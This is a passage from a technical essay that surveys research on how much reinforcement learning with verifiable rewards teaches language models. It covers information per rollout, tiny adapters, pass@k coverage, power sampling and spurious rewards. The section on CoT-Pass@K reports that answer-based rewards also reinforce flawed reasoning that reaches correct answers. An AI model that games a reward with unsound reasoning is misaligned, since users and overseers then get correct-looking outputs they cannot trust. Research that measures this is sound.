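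A correct label supplies at least as much information as learning whether a guess was right, because anyone who has the label can check the guess. Suppose a model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible answers. Learning which one is right gives 1.30 bits on average, while learning only whether a sampled answer is right gives 0.89. Patel also finds that RL supplies more information per sample than supervised learning once the success rate passes 50%, but this result comes from an uneven comparison. It measures supervised learning by the surprise of one particular right answer and RL by an average over success and failure.

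The correction strengthens Patel's main point about low success rates. He assumes that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 then needs five such improvements, and RL supplies close to one bit per rollout only during the last. This assumption is loose, since the scaling laws behind it describe prediction loss, not success at tasks. But the conclusion agrees with the two-output model, in which a behaviour ten times as rare took about ten times as long to learn. A fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the information per rollout by a factor of seven.

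Besides raising the success rate before RL, developers can order tasks by difficulty so that the model keeps getting problems it solves about half the time. Patel suggests that self-play worked well for game-playing systems partly because an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the win rate near 50%. He also thinks the small amount of information RL supplies at low success rates explains why RLVR seems only to elicit what a model can already do.

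### Bits of selection

Bits can measure the effect of a training stage as well as the information it receives. If training raises the probability of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it has supplied $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits of selection. A rise from 0.1% to 90% is a factor of 900, or about 10 bits.

Imitation looks far more important than RL by this measure. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write one particular 20-token solution once in $10^{100}$ attempts. If pretraining and SFT raise that to one in 1,000, they have supplied 322 bits. An invented example with these numbers has been used to argue that language models still owe their abilities mostly to imitation, while explicitly conceding that RL matters a great deal in practice, because a coding assistant is a useful product if it works 90% of the time but not if it works 0.1% of the time.

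The 322 bits depend heavily on using random typing as the starting point. The estimate for imitation would be about twice as large for a solution twice as long, even if that solution were no harder to find for someone who knew the subject. The 10 bits for RL also depend on the choice of task. Suppose a task needs 20 steps in a row, and RL raises the success rate on each step from 10% to 95%, which is about 3.2 bits per step. Success at the whole task then rises from one in $10^{20}$ to 36%, which is 65 bits. So the same training can look like a modest reweighting when measured on single steps, or like the creation of a practically absent ability when measured on the whole task.

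### Few bits about the right thing

Another reply accepts that RL supplies few bits but argues that they are unusually useful. Most of the information in text is about which word somebody happened to choose, whereas a reward is about whether the task succeeded, which is what the developer wants to improve. On this view, pretraining supplies a huge amount of both signal and noise, while RL supplies a little signal with much less noise. This would explain why RL can sharply improve a model's performance in a few hundred steps, and sometimes in as few as ten. Patel agrees that RL's bits are more valuable than pretraining's.

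Supporters of this reply cite a comparison between RL and SFT on the model's own successful rollouts. SFT computes a loss on every token, so a simple count of bits per token seems to imply that it should easily beat RL. They report that SFT does worse, and conclude that RL's objective makes the difference.

The prediction doesn't follow, because the model wrote those tokens itself. They contain a lot of randomness, but the only outside information is the checker's verdict on each rollout. In plain REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, failed rollouts don't contribute to the update, so a single step of SFT on fresh, correct rollouts moves the model in the same average direction as a REINFORCE step. The two methods can still produce different results because of how they use failures, how they weight easy and hard prompts, and how old their samples are.

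Experiments do not show a consistent advantage for RL either. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, matched or beat two more elaborate methods, PPO and iterative DPO. It also compared variants of GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found that GRPO's main benefit came from discarding prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

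*Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge computer code, had more trouble with RAFT. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 51.2 when it trained on all its correct responses. Easy prompts produced more correct responses than hard ones and so dominated the training. Limiting each group to five correct responses raised the score to 67.2. *Aletheia* takes RAFT's instability as evidence that RL needs failed samples too, but the 16-point gain also shows how much such a comparison depends on small choices in the SFT method.

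*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on correct samples alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$, while penalising incorrect samples alone often matched GRPO. A repeated form of SFT that used both kinds of sample also performed about as well as GRPO. When RL outperforms SFT on the model's own correct samples, it is therefore probably because RL also learns from the incorrect ones.

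This supports a narrower version of the signal-and-noise account, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If a phrase appears equally often in successful and failed rollouts, RL raises its probability after the successes and lowers it after the failures, and these changes cancel out over many samples. A habit that appears mostly in successes keeps becoming more likely. In SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations, nothing marks the phrase as irrelevant, so the model learns it along with everything else.

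### How small an update RL needs

If RL supplies little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to each weight matrix. The rank is the width of those narrow matrices, so at rank 1 each addition is one column multiplied by one row.

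They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They chose a Llama model because the Qwen models' pretraining data was known to improve their maths, which would have made it harder to see what RL taught. For each rank, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the best result with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. A larger run with Qwen3-8B-Base on the DeepMath dataset gave similar results, and the models trained with small adapters also learned to backtrack and check their work. In supervised learning, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had trained on enough data.

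The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters to store them in. The adapter matched full fine-tuning, as the information argument predicts. But because it had so much spare capacity, the result can't show how little information the model needed.

Thinking Machines Lab also gives a short proof of the limit. The update from one rollout is $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$, where $S$ is the gradient of the rollout's log probability and Adv is its advantage. Given the training so far, $S$ depends on what the model wrote but not on the unknown reward function $R$. Whatever the update reveals about $R$ must therefore come through the advantage:

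$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, and the right side is the entropy of a single number. Model size doesn't appear in the bound.

Morris and colleagues tested much smaller updates. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains only a handful of parameters, which fixed random matrices convert into weight changes across the network's layers. With 13 parameters, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while SFT reached 83%. The RL run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four rollouts per problem, which produced 90,000 graded answers, but the final update took up only 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

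Those scores exaggerate what the model learned about maths. Another table in the same paper, using a baseline from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, so a good part of the rise from 76% may reflect answer format or the test set-up. Harder problems give better evidence. Across six maths tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. The comparison with SFT is also limited, because the SFT runs used supplied solutions. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

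Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The instruction "Check each step of the sum" is also 26 characters long, and it can change how a model works through a problem because the model already knows how to check a sum. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues tested only maths, so their result may not carry over to other subjects.

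### Few bits can still generalise

A very small update leaves little room to memorise training answers, so whatever it stores has to work on many problems at once. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose training uses $m$ prompts drawn at random, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe the change to the model. With enough samples per prompt, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

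$$\text{accuracy on new prompts} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on training prompts} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a 208-bit update and 7,500 prompts, with $\delta$ at 5%, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. For an adapter with 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, the formula allows a gap of more than 4,000 points, so it guarantees nothing. That adapter may still generalise well, but we can't infer that from its size.

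Zhu and colleagues trained models with ordinary RL, then used distillation to transfer what the models had learned into very small TinyLoRA updates. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original performance in maths, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's. The experiment shows how compactly a model can store the gains from RL. It doesn't show that pass-or-fail rewards could have produced the small updates directly, because distillation gives feedback on every token. The main guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so a model could meet it on school word problems and still fail at geometry.

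### Facts, strategies and the limit on RL

The limit is severe for facts. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model a person's date of birth, which appears nowhere in its training text, and the model knows only the century. There are about 36,500 possible dates, so the date carries about 15 bits of information. One SFT example can state it. If the model instead guessed at random and received a pass-or-fail reward, it would need about 36,500 rollouts on average to guess the date once. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would find about 145 such dates. Learning English this way from random weights would be even harder, because the model would almost never write a sentence that earned a reward.

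One bit can change a model's behaviour greatly if the model can already produce the alternatives. A single bit could decide whether a bilingual model answers every question in English or in French. Some researchers make the same point about reasoning strategies and goals, which may take little information to specify but affect almost everything a model does. A complete RL algorithm, for example, fits into a few hundred lines of code.

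Such a program is short because the programming language and its libraries already provide most of what it needs. Similarly, a strategy such as "try a simpler case first" is short only for a model that has already learned what a simpler case is. A short description also doesn't make a strategy easy for RL to find. Patel worries that a model will sample a narrow trick for one type of problem much more often than a general method of stepping back and thinking. If both earn the same reward, the trick becomes more common and the general method becomes rarer.

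Ord expects a similar problem with breadth. He points out that DeepMind's early RL systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made a system worse at learning another. RL trains a model on tasks that a developer chose, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind. He therefore predicts that as RL grows, models will improve greatly on the chosen tasks but show fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit count alone can't settle this hypothesis about transfer, because a few bits could specify either a narrow trick or a general habit.

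The one-bit limit also applies only to information from the reward. During RL, a model with tools may read web pages or error messages that contain facts it has never seen. If it repeats one of those facts in a successful rollout, the update makes it more likely to write that fact again. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment's responses could learn much more from each rollout.

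## Can the starting model already solve what the RL-trained model solves?

If a short run of RL mostly makes rare successes common, the starting model should solve the same problems as the trained model given enough attempts. Researchers test this by sampling both models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem. In maths, the starting model usually catches up and often solves more problems than the trained one. On a few other tasks, it stays behind even after a thousand or more attempts.

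### Why pass@k curves cross

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ samples per problem and record whether any of them is right. The result is noisy, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct samples and calculate the chance that a random subset of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average this over all the problems. If 2 samples out of 16 are correct, pass@4 on that problem is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. At $k=n$ the formula gives 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single sample can change the far end of a curve.

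On a single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k at every $k$, but this doesn't have to hold for averages over several problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and after RL the rates are 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but as $k$ grows, average pass@k approaches 100% for the base model and only 50% for the RL-trained model.

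| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The base model takes the lead at seven attempts because it eventually solves the hard problem and the RL model never does. Unless sampling error caused it, a crossing like this proves that training made the model worse at one or more problems. The model may still have learned to solve a few new problems, since a larger number of losses can outweigh those gains.

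### Yue and colleagues' experiments

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six maths benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems containing pictures. The starting models in those two areas had already been fine-tuned.

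Each pair of models received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The sampling temperature was 0.6, which makes already likely tokens somewhat more likely. Answers to the maths problems could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the largest $k$ was typically between 128 and 1,024.

With one attempt per problem ($k=1$), the RL models scored higher in every comparison, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. One of the stronger RL models began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024, but its base model still overtook it with enough attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting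 model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes get right without any working. The base model then had valid solutions for five of six hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model for four of six.

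They also used perplexity to measure how well the base model predicted the RL model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for text that a model predicts well. They sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions. This is weak evidence that the base model would have written them, because two problems are very few and an average over tokens can hide one decisive choice. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in 1,000 raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, yet the base model would choose that token only once in a thousand attempts.

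DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, including some it would not have written itself. Unlike the RL models, it stayed well above its base model at every $k$, so network size did not limit the RL models' coverage.

Yue and colleagues report in their abstract that base models achieve higher pass@k than their RL-trained versions when $k$ is large, but their most controlled experiment supports this less clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 started at 69.1% and ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six algorithms slightly above the base model. On MATH500, all six ended slightly above it.

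Coverage fell as GRPO training continued, with pass@256 on the 821 test problems dropping from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450. By then the run had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and accuracy was 42.5% on those problems and 28.3% on the test problems. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from overfitting to a small training set. With a KL penalty (β = 0.001), pass@128 ended much lower than without one.

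### Counting gains and losses separately

For each question, Wu and colleagues recorded whether the starting model, the RL model, both or neither produced a correct answer within the same number of samples. This shows gains that an average can hide. For most models, the number was between 1,024 and 16,384, depending on the benchmark, and the questions covered maths, programming, logic, science and facts. The OLMo comparison used 256 samples and only maths questions.

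| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. If training had changed nothing, random sampling would produce about as many gains as losses. A split of 175 losses to 48 gains is far too uneven for chance to explain, but 23 to 16 is not.

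The ratio makes new successes look rarer than they were. ProRL v2 came from an unusually long RL run on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. This starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left only 841 that RL could gain. RL lost 6.8% of the questions that the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not.

An earlier version of ProRL solved a hard graph-colouring puzzle on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% when allowed 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the RL-trained model scored higher than the starting model with one attempt (28% against 4%) but lower with 1,024 (30% against 40%). On three other puzzles, the RL-trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

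Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with RL and SFT on the same problems. On Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. SFT gave the model solutions to copy, which is consistent with the distillation result.

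### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In 1,024 random guesses, there is a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once, so pass@1024 may give a base model credit for luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct.

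They applied CoT-Pass@K to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff. On MATH-500 and AMC23, RL made little difference because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement.

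Wen and colleagues also give a reason why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $a$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $b$. In a large group of rollouts whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad -\frac{p_c(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

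With $p_c$ = 30%, $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 10%, these come to +1.18 and −0.51, so training makes sound reasoning more common on average. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of sound solutions began to rise from the start, and performance on AIME 2024 under the stricter measure improved within 20 steps. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. After 180 steps, their model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, and a substantial share of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

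The judge's mistakes matter more for the base model. If the base model finds one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the judge rejects it, the base model gets no credit for the problem, while an RL model with 300 sound solutions would still get credit after many such rejections. But a judge that sometimes accepts faulty reasoning helps whichever model reaches more correct answers by luck, which is usually the base model. Wen and colleagues varied how many of the repeated judgments had to be favourable, and the gap on AIME remained.

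Luck can't be the whole explanation for crossing curves. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. They also checked base-model solutions to some hard problems by hand and found sound ones for most of those problems. The CoT-Pass@K results do show that many of one base model's rare successes on recent, difficult maths problems were not real solutions, but those results come from a single pair of models.

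### What a thousand attempts can tell

The method doesn't determine which $k$ to use. In the example with two problems, the RL model does better at six attempts and the base model does better at seven. Yue and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that 128 or 1,024 samples is a realistic amount of computation.

A sensible number of attempts also depends on the task. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Random guessing would score 99% with 16 attempts per question, so pass@1024 on that benchmark is almost useless as a measure of scientific knowledge.

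Most people who use a model see one answer. They would need to recognise the right answer among hundreds to benefit from a base model's coverage. In the example, the base model gets the hard problem right about 5 times in 256, and a majority vote would discard those correct answers. A programmer with a complete set of tests could find the working version, but someone who wants legal advice probably couldn't pick out the right answer. Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. The rise from 16% to 45% at one attempt is more relevant to usefulness.

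Coverage still matters to a developer who plans more RL, because further training can only reinforce solutions that the model still finds.

### Tasks on which coverage grows

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts. They drew 1,024 samples per test problem from each model before and after RL.

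| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
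| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Coverage fell in five of the six maths comparisons. It rose for both models on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes across a grid, although neither had trained on it. Gemma's first attempts at BoxNet got worse while its coverage nearly doubled. A second Qwen model, trained on both maths and 5,000 programming problems, reached 67% on BoxNet. Cheng and colleagues suggest that coverage grows mostly where the starting model succeeds very rarely.

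The AIME changes are smaller than the percentages suggest, since each comes from only two problems. Qwen's score fell on AIME 2024 because the RL model never solved two problems that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once, in 1,024 attempts each. Its score rose on AIME 2025 because of two problems that the RL model solved, one 24 times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes like these could easily be chance. They add that even a problem with no successes in 1,024 samples may have a success rate of up to 0.29%.

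Some losses are too big to be chance. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of those solutions sorted the list first. After RL on maths and programming, none of 1,024 attempts succeeded, because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of successful attempts from 0 to 74. Over the whole benchmark, the trained model solved 12 problems that the base model didn't and failed to solve 22 that the base model did, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

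### Routes that the base model didn't show

After training, a model can solve the same problems as before by different methods, and counting correct answers would not show the change. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the reasoning on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each of Qwen3-14B-Base and its maths-trained version. One language model described the strategy behind each response. It then sorted the descriptions into groups, which Cheng and colleagues call routes, without being told which model had produced each response. A second language model checked the results.

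After RL, the average number of methods used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, and all 16 of the RL model's responses used the same one of those three, a binary search. But 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For example, on a question about finding one text pattern near another, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used a binary search.

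A route's absence from 16 base-model samples is only weak evidence that the route is new. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. If a route never appears, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is still 17%. Suppose a model uses one main route for 90% of its responses and ten others for 1% each. In two batches of 16 responses drawn with no training in between, about 8.5% of the second batch would take routes missing from the first. Part of the 12.7% must come from this effect, and comparing a second batch of base responses with the first would show how much.

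### How reweighting can widen coverage

Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a simplified model in which a solver picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then carries it out. RL raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems, and the change carries over to a new problem $x'$ to the extent that the network represents the two problems in similar ways. After long training with a vanishingly small KL penalty, only the strategies with the most support from training survive on the new problem. Call them $S$. They keep their original proportions, so if $M$ is the set of strategies that work on $x'$, the chance of choosing one of them becomes

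$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x')}{\pi_0(S\mid x')}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the strategy probabilities before RL. Suppose there are three strategies and training favours algebra and working backwards.

| Strategy | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | 90% | 0% |
| Algebra | 9.95% | 99.5% |
| Working backwards | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the new problem can be solved only by guess and check, RL takes the model from nearly always solving it to never solving it. If it can be solved only by working backwards, RL raises the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 99%. Problems of the first kind lower pass@1024 on a benchmark and problems of the second kind raise it, though RL has added no strategy in either case.

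At the KL-regularised optimum, pass@k cannot fall on prompts for which training rewards the right answers, because no right answer to them becomes less likely than it was before RL. Pass@k can still fall on a benchmark, because a benchmark contains other prompts, and a preference that was rewarded in training can be wrong for them.

The model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that real RL creates new ones. It does show that wider coverage at 1,024 attempts, as on BoxNet, doesn't prove that RL created one.

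### Matching RL without training on rewards

If RL mostly reweights a model's outputs, some other way of reweighting them might work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which leaves the weights alone and needs no reward. It draws whole responses from the distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

where $p$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=4$, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

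A low sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains how this differs from power sampling. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. At a temperature of ¼, the model picks the first opening 84% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ picks the second 99.5% of the time because it leads to the most likely complete solution.

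Computing $\pi_\alpha$ exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain method. The method generates a draft, picks a position at random, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the old and new versions are under the base model. They report that the accuracy of a single final answer is about equal to that of a leading RL method, and sometimes higher.

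Power sampling targets the distribution that would be optimal under KL-penalized RL if the reward were the base model's own log probability. The optimum for a reward $R$ is proportional to $p\exp(R/\beta)$, which becomes $p^{\alpha}$ when $R = \log p$ and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. Power sampling can therefore match RL at producing correct answers only where the base model's most likely solutions tend to be correct.

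That condition doesn't always hold. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling on AIME problems with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for taking the most likely token each time. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. Power sampling inherently favors repetitive text because the model gives such text a high probability. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and a higher limit might have changed the result.

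Power sampling is also slow because it repeatedly rewrites parts of each response, up to 160 times in that test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wasted computation to rewriting at random positions, when the base and power distributions differ mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with a method that builds many responses in parallel, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

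*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) presents RandOpt, an algorithm that adds random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, scores each altered copy on a small set of task examples, and keeps the best few. Those copies then vote on each answer. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as sampling and filtering in weight space. Gan and Isola argue that useful specialists are common near the pretrained weights, and that voting helps because different copies are good at different things.

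The noise contains no information about the task, so RandOpt can learn from the examples only through its choice of copies. Choosing the best 10 out of 1,000 takes at most 78 bits, fewer than the 208 bits in the update that raised a Qwen model's maths scores. A large gain from so little information would suggest that the pretrained network already held most of what the task needs. But a vote among ten copies uses ten answers per question, so it should be compared with an RL-trained model that also votes over ten answers. A large gain also would not show that the original model could have sampled the same solutions, because a small change to the weights can make a very rare output common.

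## How far does pretraining decide what RL brings out?

If RL mostly reweights outputs a model can already produce, its results should depend heavily on the model's pretraining data. This is hard to check on popular open models such as Qwen, because their developers have not published that data. Some researchers have therefore pretrained small models on data they chose. Others have trained existing models with rewards that contain no information about the right answer, so any improvement must come from something other than feedback on correctness.

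### Pretraining on known mixtures

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Nearly all of their training mixtures combined general mathematical text with different amounts of three sets of synthetic problems with solutions. Each set has a recognisable format.

| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Format | Model that wrote the solutions |
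|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code in another style | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |

During RLVR on GSM8K questions, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same first-attempt accuracy.

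RL did not always converge on the format that was most common at the start. A model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 began RL with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it converged on the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and the TinyGSM format was again more accurate, yet the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and ended with a lower score.

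Simple reweighting doesn't predict that second result. If a model had only two formats, each with a fixed accuracy, the exact policy gradient would always favour the more accurate one. So either accuracy within the formats changed during training, or random sampling changed the outcome. Zhao and colleagues did find improvement within a format, in a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone. RL improved its performance and made its code more uniform, even in the choice of quotation marks.

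Model size also affected which format the model converged on during RL. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on prose, although before RL it had used prose least often and had been most accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer correctly in prose. In these experiments, the models converged on formats they had learned in pretraining, but neither a format's frequency nor its accuracy before RL reliably determined which one prevailed.

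RL on the easy GSM8K questions also improved the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Models whose pretraining mixtures included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points, for example from 33.4% to 43.8%. A model pretrained on TinyGSM and general mathematical text went from 4.8% to 9.6%. Zhao and colleagues credit the larger gains to the two OpenMathInstruct sets, which contain problems modelled on MATH. But the model pretrained on the mixture of TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gained only 4 points, so their explanation fits only OpenMathInstruct2. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, first-attempt accuracy barely changed, though pass@64 improved.

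### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of maths problems, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL.

| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
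| Wrong answer | Those that match a plausible answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter version also improved under all five rewards, though the random reward took more than 100 steps to help. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly under every non-random reward.

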